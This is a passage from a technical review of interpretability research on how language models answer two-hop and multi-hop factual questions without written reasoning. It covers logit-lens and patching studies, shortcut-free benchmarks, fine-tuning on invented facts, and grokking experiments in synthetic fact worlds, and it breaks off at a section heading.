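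A model doesn't necessarily take the obvious steps, as one of these examples shows. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions such as whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads responded when the stated colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" features with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

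## Two-hop questions: evidence for direct retrieval and for hops out of order

On the Dallas question, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a step-by-step route and a shortcut in parallel. The balance between the two may vary with the kind of question. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)), mainly in Llama 3 3B, a small 2024 model. In some tasks they could decode the middle value f(x), but in others they found no trace of it even when the model answered correctly. Liu and colleagues raise a different problem in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026). On questions with more than two hops, they could often decode the final answer at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity.

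### Eighteen tasks with a middle value

The tasks cover facts, word meanings, arithmetic, spelling and colours. One task goes from a film to its director to the director's birth year, and another goes from an English word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation.

The prompts don't name f or g. Each contains ten solved examples followed by a new input. For instance, a prompt might list ten film titles, each with a year, and then "Cape Fear". The model has to infer that each year is the director's year of birth. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out phrases such as "the director of" because this wording could push the model towards the step-by-step route. Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues named both relations, so their results may differ from Khandelwal and Pavlick's partly because of the prompts.

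To look for the middle value, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens at every layer and at all positions from the new input to the end of the prompt. They then computed

signal = highest value of 1/rank across layers and positions

Here "rank" refers to the middle value's first token. A signal of 1 means this token ranked first somewhere, and a signal below 0.1 means it never reached the top ten. Some tasks can be done in two orders, such as translating a word and then finding its antonym, or the reverse. In those tasks, the middle value from either order counted.

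They kept only examples where the model could solve every hop separately. They dropped six tasks that had fewer than ten examples where the model also solved the chained version, leaving twelve tasks.

Nearly every example in the antonym-then-Spanish task had a strong signal for the middle value, but almost none in the film task did. In the first task, the middle value between "bogus" and "auténtico" is "authentic". In the film task, the model could get from *Cape Fear* to 1942, the director's birth year, without any readable sign of Martin Scorsese.

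Across all examples, 82% had a signal either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret these groups as two ways of processing, direct and compositional. But the formula exaggerates the split. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and only ranks 3 to 10 give a value in between, so even a smooth spread of ranks would leave few examples in the middle.

The signal only weakly predicts whether the model succeeds, accounting for 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). When the researchers pooled all tasks, the middle value was clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones. But within individual tasks they found it in many wrong answers too, and they suspect that the pooled difference comes from the mix of tasks. Biran and colleagues likewise decoded the bridge entity in many questions that their models got wrong.

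### The gap across tasks and models

Llama 3 3B had a compositionality gap on all 18 tasks. It failed 20% to 100% of the chained questions whose hops it could solve. How often it could solve the hops in a task did not predict how often it could then combine them (r² = 0.00).

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared model sizes on only four of the tasks. As in Llama 3, the gap narrowed with size in OLMo 2, an open model family, where it fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. In both families, each increase in size narrowed the gap by less than the one before.

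Some of this gap may come from the bare prompts. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap remained but shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. The original figures therefore reflect the difficulty of inferring the task from examples as well as the difficulty of chaining the hops.

### Translation in embedding space

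Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for a property that predicts which tasks show a middle value. They found one in the geometry of the model's token vectors. In geometry, a translation moves every point by the same amount in the same direction. A task is close to a translation if

u(g(f(x))) ≈ e(x) + t

where e(x) is the average embedding of the input's tokens and u(g(f(x))) is the vector for the answer's first token in the model's output matrix. The shift t is the same for every input in the task.

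Suppose two films have the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 1), and their answers have the output vectors (4, 6) and (6, 5). Adding (3, 4) to each film's embedding gives the output vector of its answer. A model could then get from film to answer by adding one fixed vector, without representing the director.

Antonyms make this difficult. If one shift took "hot" to "frío" (cold) and "cold" to "caliente" (hot), then subtracting one equation from the other would give

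u(frío) − u(caliente) ≈ e(hot) − e(cold)

The difference between the Spanish words would have to point the opposite way from their meanings. If the model arranges input and output words in similar ways, a single shift can't do this, and the model needs some other computation.

As predicted, tasks closer to a translation tended to have a weaker middle value, with an r² of 0.65 across the twelve tasks. In four other models (Llama 3 and OLMo 2, up to 13 billion parameters), r² ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. A general linear transformation, which can also rotate and stretch the vectors, predicted the signal less well, with an average r² of 0.53 over the five models.

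Twelve tasks are a small sample, and three of them combine antonyms with a foreign language, so the tasks are not all independent tests. The correlation also doesn't show that the model adds a fixed vector when it answers.

A narrow range of answers could produce the same pattern. Llama 3 splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of "1942" is "194", which many directors share. If all the answers in a task have similar output vectors, one shift will land near most of them whatever the film. The geometry of the second hop alone also predicted the signal (r² = 0.51), while the geometry of the first hop did not (r² = 0.02). This result fits the same explanation, because only the second hop has the same answers as the full task.

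The relationship also depends on the decoder. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes that inserts the vector into a prompt of repeated tokens and checks which token the model repeats next. The signals looked broadly similar, but the r² with geometry fell to 0.30. They suggest the logit lens may be better suited to finding middle values, because this version of Patchscopes was designed to decode the model's next token.

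### Testing whether the model uses the middle value

Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran an activation patching test, which is better evidence for two routes than decoding is. They chose pairs of tasks with the same first hop, such as antonym-then-German and antonym-then-Spanish. They ran the German task on one word, took a vector from the place where that word's antonym was most readable, and inserted it at layer 18 of a run of the Spanish task on a different word. If later layers compute the answer from the antonym, the output should move towards the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym.

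It did, but only in part. In the antonym tasks, the original answer fell by an average of 0.95 on the paper's measure, while the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym rose by 0.20 and the German translation by 0.24. The vector therefore carried the antonym, along with either the German answer or an instruction to translate into German. The effects were smaller in tasks that go from a product to its company and then to the company's headquarters or chief executive.

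The intervention's effect differed clearly between examples with a strong signal and examples with a weak one. This suggests that the weak-signal examples depend less on a middle value at that location. But the researchers chose the location using examples where the middle value was readable, so the result would be the same if the model held the value somewhere else in the weak-signal examples.

### A bridge entity that the logit lens misses

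Khandelwal and Pavlick call a case "direct" when they detect no middle value, but they acknowledge that their methods decode only some of what a model represents. How much this limitation matters depends on how often the logit lens misses a bridge entity that the model represents.

The logit lens can miss nearly all bridge entities. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B could recall. At the point where the model states the answer, the lens ranked the answer among the top ten tokens in 78% of cases. The same entity would be the bridge in a two-hop question that described it, for example as "the country of citizenship of" a named person. At the end of such a description, the lens ranked the entity in the top ten in at most 0.1% of cases at any layer from 8 to 26.

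The vector still contained information about the entity. As a reference, Shi recorded how the model represents an entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". The test used 154 questions, each with a real bridge entity and a false alternative. The unedited model's vector at layer 24 was closer to the real entity's reference in 77% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Shi also replaced the vector at the end of the description with the reference vector for the alternative entity. Three unedited models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, then gave the answer that fits the alternative in 57% to 68% of 213 questions. Later layers can evidently use an entity from a position where the logit lens finds almost none. As with other swaps, though, the models may not normally answer this way.

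This weakens the contrast between films and antonyms. An antonym is usually a common word, and the model may represent it much as it would when about to write it. The test for Scorsese only checks for "Martin", the first token of his name, which may have little to do with how the middle layers represent him. The model could therefore retrieve the director as an intermediate step in the film task without the test detecting it.

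Whether a bridge entity counts as present also depends on the threshold. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and counts a bridge entity as present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer. A token ranked 50th would meet this threshold but have a signal of only 0.02 in Khandelwal and Pavlick's study. Research on function vectors, which represent a task rather than an entity, provides another reason for caution about lens results. According to *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), these vectors can steer a model's output even where the logit lens can't decode the answer.

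### When the final answer appears first

A model that reasons step by step should resolve the hops in order. Liu and colleagues tested this in GPT-J (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024) on questions with two to four hops. They used Patchscopes with much the same prompt as Biran and colleagues, sampled three continuations per vector, and recorded the first layer where each entity appeared.

With two hops, the bridge entity appeared at the subject before the final answer appeared at the last position on average, as expected. With four hops in Llama 3, the final answer first appeared at the last position at layer 4.24 on average, while the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

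The two averages can come from different questions, so Liu and colleagues also compared the two entities within each question where they had decoded both.

| Hops | Questions with both entities decoded | Final answer appeared earlier | Final answer appeared earlier or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| Three | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| Four | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

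This rules out the simplest objection to the averages. It also shows that the order was reversed in more than a third of the two-hop questions, which the averages hide.

Early appearances may still be accidental. A vector from a shallow layer gives the second prompt little information, and the model may respond with a common country or city that happens to be correct. A single early match determines the first layer, even if many later attempts fail. To address this, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question, either across the whole dataset or within each question.

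In Llama 3, the four-hop inversion remained after both filters but was smaller. The final answer appeared at layer 5.76 and the bridge entity at layer 5.93 with the first filter, and at layers 5.10 and 5.88 with the second. In GPT-J, the corresponding order was not inverted after filtering: the bridge entity appeared at the subject at about layer 5, and the final answer appeared at the last position at about layer 12. GPT-J showed an inversion only when both entities came from the last position, where the final answer appeared at layer 11.93 and the bridge entity at layer 13.00 with the first filter. The filters are imperfect because a lucky guess of the right type, such as a city in a question about a capital, can closely resemble the question.

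Patchscopes can also add a hop. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest inserting a country's vector into "The capital of X is" to see whether the model can produce the capital, which requires another fact. The descriptive prompt used here doesn't ask for a capital, but the layers after the insertion can still compute further from what the vector contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of internal vectors gave no information that the describing model couldn't get from the original input. The second run may therefore have worked out an answer decoded from layer 4 using information about the question.

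### Broad recall followed by selection

Liu and colleagues explain the inversion with a recall-and-extract account. Early MLP layers make many related entities more likely at once, including some from later hops, and attention in deeper layers then selects the one that answers the question. This selection step resembles how a model extracts an attribute in single-fact recall.

They distinguish two forms of recall. Vertical recall builds up through the layers at one position, as when the vector at "Imagine" comes to include information about John Lennon. Horizontal recall builds up along the prompt, as later tokens gather more context. By the end of a long question about the capital of some person's country, the last position may already favour a few likely capitals even if the model has not identified the person.

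They describe the final answer as the result of several routes:

P(answer) ≈ P(step-by-step) × P(hop 1) × P(hop 2) × … + P(direct) × P(answer if direct) + other routes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the step-by-step route has a weight of 0.8 and each hop succeeds with a probability of 0.8, while the direct route has a weight of 0.2 and succeeds with a probability of 0.3. With two hops, the step-by-step route contributes 0.51 and the direct route 0.06, or about 10% of the total. With four hops, the contributions are 0.33 and 0.06, and the direct route's share rises to about 15%. This could explain why the direct route matters more in longer questions, provided that it doesn't weaken as quickly as the step-by-step route. That is a strong assumption, because texts that link both ends of a four-hop chain are probably rare.

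The account also covers failures where the model knows each individual fact. In these cases, Liu and colleagues decoded later-hop entities less often than in correct answers. Even in deep layers, the final answer often had no clear lead over the bridge entities. Liu and colleagues argue that back-patching helps because it strengthens early recall of the answer, whereas Biran and colleagues think it gives a late second hop more layers to work with. Back-patching should help under either explanation, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. The equation is also flexible enough to fit almost any pattern of results unless researchers measure the weights of the routes separately.

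### Testing the early answer

Liu and colleagues inserted corrupted activations into an otherwise clean run to test whether early information at the last position affects the answer. They chose this over causal tracing because corrupting the subject would disrupt the whole chain, whereas a change at the last position leaves everything before it intact.

In GPT-J, corrupting shallow activations affected the answer more at the last tokens than at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. Disrupting attention in deep layers at the last position had clear effects that also grew with the number of hops, as the extraction part of the account predicts.

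Decoding gives clearer evidence of an early answer in Llama 3 than in GPT-J, but the interventions show that Llama 3 depends little on shallow activations at the last position. GPT-J depends on them more, though after filtering, its four-hop answers first appear only around layer 12 of 28. Even the GPT-J result doesn't show that the model was using an early answer, because corrupting those activations would also damage information about the relation that later layers need.

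Liu and colleagues hypothesize that this signal is like an intuition that can bias the final choice without directing the reasoning. The causal mask supports part of this hypothesis, because nothing at the last position can affect the earlier positions where the model may be resolving the first hop.

*Relation Before Entity* (2026) gives another reason to think that an answer can be decoded well before it controls the model's output. It tested single-step prompts, such as questions about a country, and measured the layer at which information at the last position began to control the output. Information about the relation did so in the middle layers, but information about the particular entity did so only in late layers.

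### Which step-by-step claims survive

Interventions still support the claim that models can compute an answer from a bridge entity. In several models, replacing a state, a country or an antonym moved the answer in the predicted direction. Failing to detect a signal, or decoding one early, does not contradict this result.

The evidence for the claim is strongest for tasks such as finding the capital of a US state and much weaker for finding a director's year of birth, so it doesn't support extending the claim to all two-hop questions. Khandelwal and Pavlick found both kinds of task in the same model, so an average over many relations doesn't reliably show how the model handles any one of them.

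The claim that early layers resolve the first hop and later layers the second describes only the average two-hop question in the models tested. The order in which Patchscopes decodes the entities varies from question to question, and in Llama 3 it usually reverses for four-hop questions. This order is also only indirect evidence of the order of computation. Yao and colleagues found that early edits worked better for the first hop and late edits for the second. Their finding doesn't depend on decoding, so it still supports the claim about the average question.

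The evidence for direct retrieval is limited. For the film task, the evidence is that the logit lens doesn't show the bridge entity, but the logit lens can miss an entity that the model represents. The direct connections in the Dallas graph are more positive evidence, though they come from a single prompt.

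## Tests that rule out remembered answers

A model may correctly complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" by recalling a link between the song and Yoko Ono instead of combining two facts. Researchers have tried to rule this out by choosing questions whose first entity and final answer don't occur together in training text, teaching existing models invented facts, or training new models on an artificial world in which the researchers control every fact.

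### Questions without a direct link

Yang and colleagues examined the problem in their second study of two-hop questions, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model can answer correctly without using the year, because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together, or because "United States" is a common answer to questions about countries. Biran and colleagues' filters can miss the direct link between Johansson and the United States.

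Training documents often mention a question's first entity together with its answer. For 85% of the questions in an older celebrity set by Press and colleagues, the two appeared together in at least one document of a single public training corpus.

To build a cleaner set, Yang and colleagues generated about 100,000 questions from Wikidata. They removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared together in any document across six public corpora, which contain 4.8 billion documents. They also excluded names that give away the bridge entity, such as "University of Washington", and questions where another well-known fact connects the first entity to the answer. The Johansson question would be excluded for the last reason, since she was born in the United States. The final set, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions.

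Each model's score, called latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly among those whose single hops it knows. This is the counterpart of the compositionality gap. It excludes questions that the model could answer without the first entity and those where it wrote out the bridge entity. Of 41 models, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 8.4%, followed by GPT-4o at 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. On a comparison set with nearly the same mix of relations but none of the precautions, scores without written reasoning were about three times as high on average.

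The low totals mostly come from questions whose bridge entity is a year. These make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% on them and GPT-4o 5.7%. On the 166 questions whose bridge entity is a country, the two models scored 82.6% and 84.5%. The filter leaves few country questions because people and universities often appear in the same document as facts about their country.

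Yang and colleagues speculate that models do better with countries because training text covers facts about countries more often, sometimes already in combination. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes decoded the bridge entity more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which fits the difference in scores. However, the country scores come from few questions, and a university's name may still hint at its country even after the most obvious cases are removed.

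Most developers also keep their models' training data private, so the public corpora are only a stand-in for it. OLMo 7B is an exception, with a fully public training sequence. Yang and colleagues found 110 cases where OLMo answered both single-fact questions correctly at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the two-hop question correctly at some point in 13 of them, and in 12 of those 13 it had learned the single facts first. No training sequence contained both the first entity and the answer. This is cleaner evidence than the SOCRATES scores, but it shows that OLMo could combine facts only occasionally.

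Newer models do better on similar questions. In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published test results for models answering without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. His questions differ from those in SOCRATES, so his scores aren't directly comparable with SOCRATES scores. Both models date from 2025, and the strongest current systems may score higher.

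A three-hop question requires the model to join facts twice. If the two joins succeeded independently, each as often as the single join in a two-hop question, the three-hop scores would be about 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 10% for Opus 4. The real scores are close to these, as we would expect if the models chained facts one at a time. The comparison is rough, because some facts are harder than others and a model may still have stored some of the combined answers.

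### Teaching a model invented facts

A model can't have stored an answer about people who don't exist. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

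They created 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and their two-hop questions formed the test. Each question appeared in 30 wordings.

All four models recalled the single facts well and usually combined them when they could write out the steps. Without written reasoning, their accuracy stayed at chance. In the two open models, where the researchers could also measure answer probabilities, the correct answer was about as probable as one chosen at random from the test set.

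Balesni and colleagues found evidence against what they first suspected, that accuracy was low because the model stored the facts in the wrong layers. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it can't look up the birthplace after finding Hay. But if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be near 50%. The researchers also forced the right order in Llama by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only higher layers on the second, but accuracy didn't recover.

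Another attempt added a training objective that rewarded the model for encoding the bridge entity at the end of its description, in layer 10 of 32. The model learned to do this for the chains in the training data but not for new ones, and the two-hop answers didn't improve.

Llama did answer some two-hop questions when both facts appeared in the same training document. This is weaker evidence of composition, because the model can learn to link Russ directly to Showing from a document that mentions them in that order. It also answered some questions correctly when the prompt supplied both facts, mixed with facts from ten other chains. In that case, attention could reach both facts, so the model didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

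*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can combine facts given in the prompt. Each prompt gives three people's birth years, links three more people to them by a shared year of birth, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy, and no model reliably did better, including those with 8 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. Changes to the wording and the architecture didn't help. These training runs are modest by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems, but it shows that a model can fail to combine facts even when it doesn't have to retrieve them from memory.

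### Combining an invented fact with a real one

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they invented only one of the two facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created her favourite language. The model had learned during its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It correctly answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. If it succeeded only when it knew the real fact, it combined the two facts in about 31% of the cases where it knew both.

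This success is strong evidence of composition because no text before the fine-tuning mentioned this person, and the fine-tuning text never mentioned Odersky in connection with her, so only Scala connects them. The conclusion is less certain for the study's facts about countries of birth, since a surname like Virtanen could suggest Finland by itself.

A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have learned the facts in a form that it can't combine. Fine-tuning on a small set of invented facts differs from the original training, where facts appear in far more varied contexts. In the fully invented test, each bridge entity also appeared in only one chain, so training may have done little to make the model learn a general method. That test alone might have suggested that the models couldn't combine separately learned facts at all, but the Scala result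 shows that they can in at least some cases.

Balesni and colleagues don't know why the mixed case works. They suggest that two invented facts fail to combine because the model learns "Hay" as an output in one fact and as an input in the other. Later layers may not be able to use the vector that makes the model produce "Hay" to look up Hay's birthplace. But "Scala" occurred in both roles many times during the original training. Researchers can test this kind of explanation by training models from scratch.

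### An artificial world of facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained small 8-layer GPT-2-style transformers on randomly generated facts involving 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, for a total of 40,000. A two-hop question consists of an entity followed by two relations. In "Barack, wife, birth year", for example, Michelle is the bridge entity and 1964 is the answer.

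The researchers allowed 95% of the facts, called chained facts here, to appear in two-hop training questions. They never combined the other 5%, called isolated facts here, during training. The model trains on each fact individually and on a random selection of the two-hop questions made from chained facts. One test uses new combinations of chained facts, and the other uses combinations of isolated facts.

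In the main experiment, the model correctly answered over 99% of the training questions after about 14,000 steps, but at most 9.2% of the new combinations of chained facts. Accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100% after around 50 times as many steps. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts did not improve, even after 2 million steps.

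The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of two-hop training questions to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. Language models may therefore need many examples that combine each fact with others, not just more facts.

To see what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues combined the logit lens with activation patching. They replaced the vector at the first relation ("wife") after layer 5 with the vector from a run with a different first relation, and counted how often the model's answer changed. Early in training, the answer rarely changed, although the logit lens already revealed the bridge entity at that position. As the model generalised, the same replacement changed the answer much more often.

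The model had therefore computed the bridge entity before using it. Earlier in training, it probably retrieved the answer directly from the whole question. After grokking, layers 1 to 5 find the bridge entity, and layers 6 to 8 use it to find the answer.

### Why the second hop needs its fact in later layers

When the model answers the one-step question "Michelle, birth year", it can look up the answer in its lower layers, because Michelle's token is in the prompt. In "Barack, wife, birth year", the model has to compute Michelle first, and it finishes doing so at layer 5, after the lower layers have run. The birth year must then be looked up in the upper layers, so they need their own copy of the fact that Michelle was born in 1964.

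The upper layers learn a copy of a fact only if it occurs as the second hop of some training question. Isolated facts never do, so the model can learn them perfectly in the lower layers and still be unable to use them after a first hop.

The need for copies also explains why the model eventually changes its method. Wang and colleagues compare how many facts each method has to store. With their main settings, the numbers are

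memorising: 40,000 single facts + 273,600 training questions = 313,600

step by step: at most 2 × 40,000 = 80,000

Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, tends to favour the more efficient method in the long run. This count is only a proxy for each method's complexity, but it correctly predicts that the change happens faster with more two-hop questions per fact or with stronger weight decay.

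A comparison task tests the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained models to identify which of two entities has the higher value for an attribute such as age. The model can retrieve both ages in the same lower layers, because neither depends on the other, and then compare them in the upper layers. This task also needed long training, but here the models did generalise to isolated facts. The difficulty is therefore specific to using one retrieved fact to retrieve another.

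### Isolated facts in the first and second hop

Wang and colleagues' test with isolated facts changed both hops at once. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the hops separately in a similar artificial world. Their model first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new combinations of chained facts, and finally learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the first hop and a chained fact in the second. It never learned to answer questions with an isolated fact in the second hop.

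A further experiment confirmed the role of the second hop by removing certain facts from that position in all two-hop training questions. The model then failed whenever a test question needed one of these facts in the second hop, even though it could use the same facts in the first. The successes in these experiments therefore show that a model can combine facts in new ways, but only if the second fact was already used as a second hop in training.

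The causal mask helps explain why the first hop is easier, since it makes the vector at "wife" identical in "Barack, wife" and "Barack, wife, birth year". Learning the single fact therefore directly shapes the vector used to answer the two-hop question. The second hop lacks this advantage because the model must retrieve the birth year from a representation of Michelle that it has computed, instead of from her token.

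Ye and colleagues also used a stricter patching test. Suppose one question asks for the city of Anna's mentor, who is Boris, and another asks for the employer of Clara's neighbour. The researchers copy the vector at "mentor" into the same position in Clara's question. The test succeeds only if the model names Boris's employer, which is not the answer to either question and which a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

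The copying worked best at the first relation in the middle layers, around layer 5 of 8. It almost never worked during the memorisation stage, even though the logit lens could already decode the bridge entity from that position in 92.1% of cases when the entity came from a chained fact. The vector contained the right name in a form that the later layers didn't yet use. This is controlled evidence that being able to decode a bridge entity doesn't establish that the model reached its answer step by step.

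### Matching representations of the bridge entity

If several people have Michelle as their wife, friend or teacher, the model will compute Michelle in many different contexts. The upper layers can only apply one stored fact to all of them if the resulting vectors are similar enough. Ye and colleagues measured the similarity of two vectors u and v as

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. For each bridge entity, they averaged the vectors that came from chained facts and compared the individual vectors with this average. The similarity rose as the model learned new combinations of chained facts. The vectors from isolated facts moved towards the same average later, when the model also began to use isolated facts in the first hop.

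Similar vectors alone were not enough for accurate answers. In larger models and on three-hop questions, the vectors became similar early, but accuracy improved only gradually. The model still has to learn to use the bridge entity once its vectors match.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, used an intervention to test the link between matching vectors and generalisation. It used nearly the same artificial world and an 8-layer model. In a two-hop question, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector after layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from a different fact. For example, they might replace the vector for Michelle as Barack's wife with one for Michelle as someone's teacher. If the two vectors are interchangeable, the answer should stay the same.

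Early in training, replacing the vector usually made the model lose the right answer. With replacement vectors from chained facts, the model began to keep the answer at the same time as it learned new combinations of chained facts. With vectors from isolated facts, both changes came later. Replacing the vector with noise made the model lose the answer, so it wasn't ignoring that position. The researchers also replaced the vector at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, which ruled out the possibility that the answer was already stored there.

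The interventions show that the vectors become interchangeable, but the evidence that this drives generalisation is mainly the timing. It is a plausible cause, because a model with interchangeable vectors for Michelle can reuse what it has learned about her in every question.

The study also used attention knockout to locate the second hop. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, blocking attention from the second relation to the first had almost no effect in the lower layers, but blocking it across layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The model looks up single facts in the lower layers but performs the second hop later. By the upper layers, the model has already found the answer to a single-fact question and only needs to convert it into an output,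 so training on single facts doesn't teach these layers to look anything up.

### Making the fact usable

If this explanation is correct, isolated facts should work in the second hop when the upper layers learn them in the right form. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested this by training layers 6 to 8 on isolated facts, using computed vectors for the entity and relation as input instead of tokens. The extra training included no two-hop questions that used these facts. Accuracy on questions with isolated second hops improved substantially, which is better evidence for the explanation than the timing of the earlier changes.

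The result may also explain why forcing the layer order didn't help Balesni and colleagues. The higher layers of their model learned Hay's birthplace from prompts that contained the token "Hay". This put the fact in later layers but didn't teach those layers to retrieve it using the representation of Hay that the model had computed from "Russ's spouse". The fact has to be stored late enough and in a form that the model can retrieve using the output of the first hop.

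A looped model solves both problems by passing its vectors through the same layers twice. The second pass can reuse the facts in the lower layers, so the model needs no separate copy. Sharing the weights also encourages the model to represent a computed entity the same way as an entity in the prompt. The similarity between the bridge entity computed at layer 5 and the same entity as an input at layer 1 was about zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

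The table compares the standard model with two looped ones. The Wikidata questions are in ordinary language.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped GPT-style model, artificial facts | Looped Llama-style model, Wikidata facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chained | Chained | About 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated | Chained | Over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| Chained | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% | 74% |
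| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% | 62% |

The improvement on isolated second hops is large for both kinds of data but depends on model size. A looped model with only four layers reached about 10% when both facts were isolated. These models were also trained for the task, so the results show that the architecture can overcome the limit, but they don't show that ordinary large language models fail for exactly this reason.

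### Chains of three and four facts

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the approach to longer chains. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 500 entities and 20 relations. The model trained on every single fact and a random selection of the questions, and was tested on up to 3,000 unseen questions. The split didn't reserve any facts to appear only on their own in training, so the test covered new combinations of facts but didn't check whether the model could use a fact as a second hop without having practised it in that role.

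The model scored 99.9% on two-hop questions after training on half of the 40,000 possible questions. With the same number of training questions, it scored 2.5% on three hops and 2.0% on four. It needed 10 times as many questions to learn three hops and 100 times as many to learn four.

The number of possible questions grows even faster, because each extra hop multiplies it by 20. The successful training sets therefore contained a smaller share of the possible questions as hops were added, falling from 50% for two hops to 25% for three and 12.5% for four. To test whether the number of relation combinations caused the need for more data, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops of a four-hop question. The original amount of data was then enough, so the number of combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain.

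Teaching the shorter chains first cut the number of questions needed for four hops from 100 times the original number to 5 times, not counting the shorter questions. Mixing short and long chains from the start helped much less. The patching results suggest that teaching shorter chains first helps because the model can build the later steps on a working mechanism for the earlier ones.

Yao and colleagues located that mechanism in the model trained on four hops. They trained simple classifiers to identify each intermediate entity from the vectors at different positions. The classifiers could reliably identify all the entities only at the last position. They then replaced the vector at that position with one from a question in which a single intermediate entity was different. Changing the first entity had the largest effect at layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and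 changing later entities mattered in later layers.

This is the order we would expect if the model worked step by step, and the dependence on each entity makes it stronger evidence than decoding. By contrast, Liu and colleagues decoded early answers from Llama 3 on four-hop questions. The small model had few ways to answer other than working through the chain, whereas Llama 3 may have learned associations from ordinary text that favour a likely answer early.

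This location differs from the one in the other artificial worlds, where the bridge entity was at the first relation. Word order may explain the difference. In "Barack, wife, birth year", the model can find Michelle before it reaches the second relation. In "the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer", the relations come first, and the model can't start the chain until Jennifer's name appears near the end.

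Yao and colleagues also prove that the required depth can grow with the number of hops. For a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, vectors of length d and numbers stored with p bits, some sets of relations require

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

to answer k-hop questions. The proof assumes that the attention weights don't depend on which entity the question names. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, with d = 768, H = 12 and p = 16, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the bound doesn't require even a second layer for a four-hop question. It describes how depth must grow for very long chains, and the patching results are the real evidence that this model used successive layers for successive hops.

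### The identity bridge

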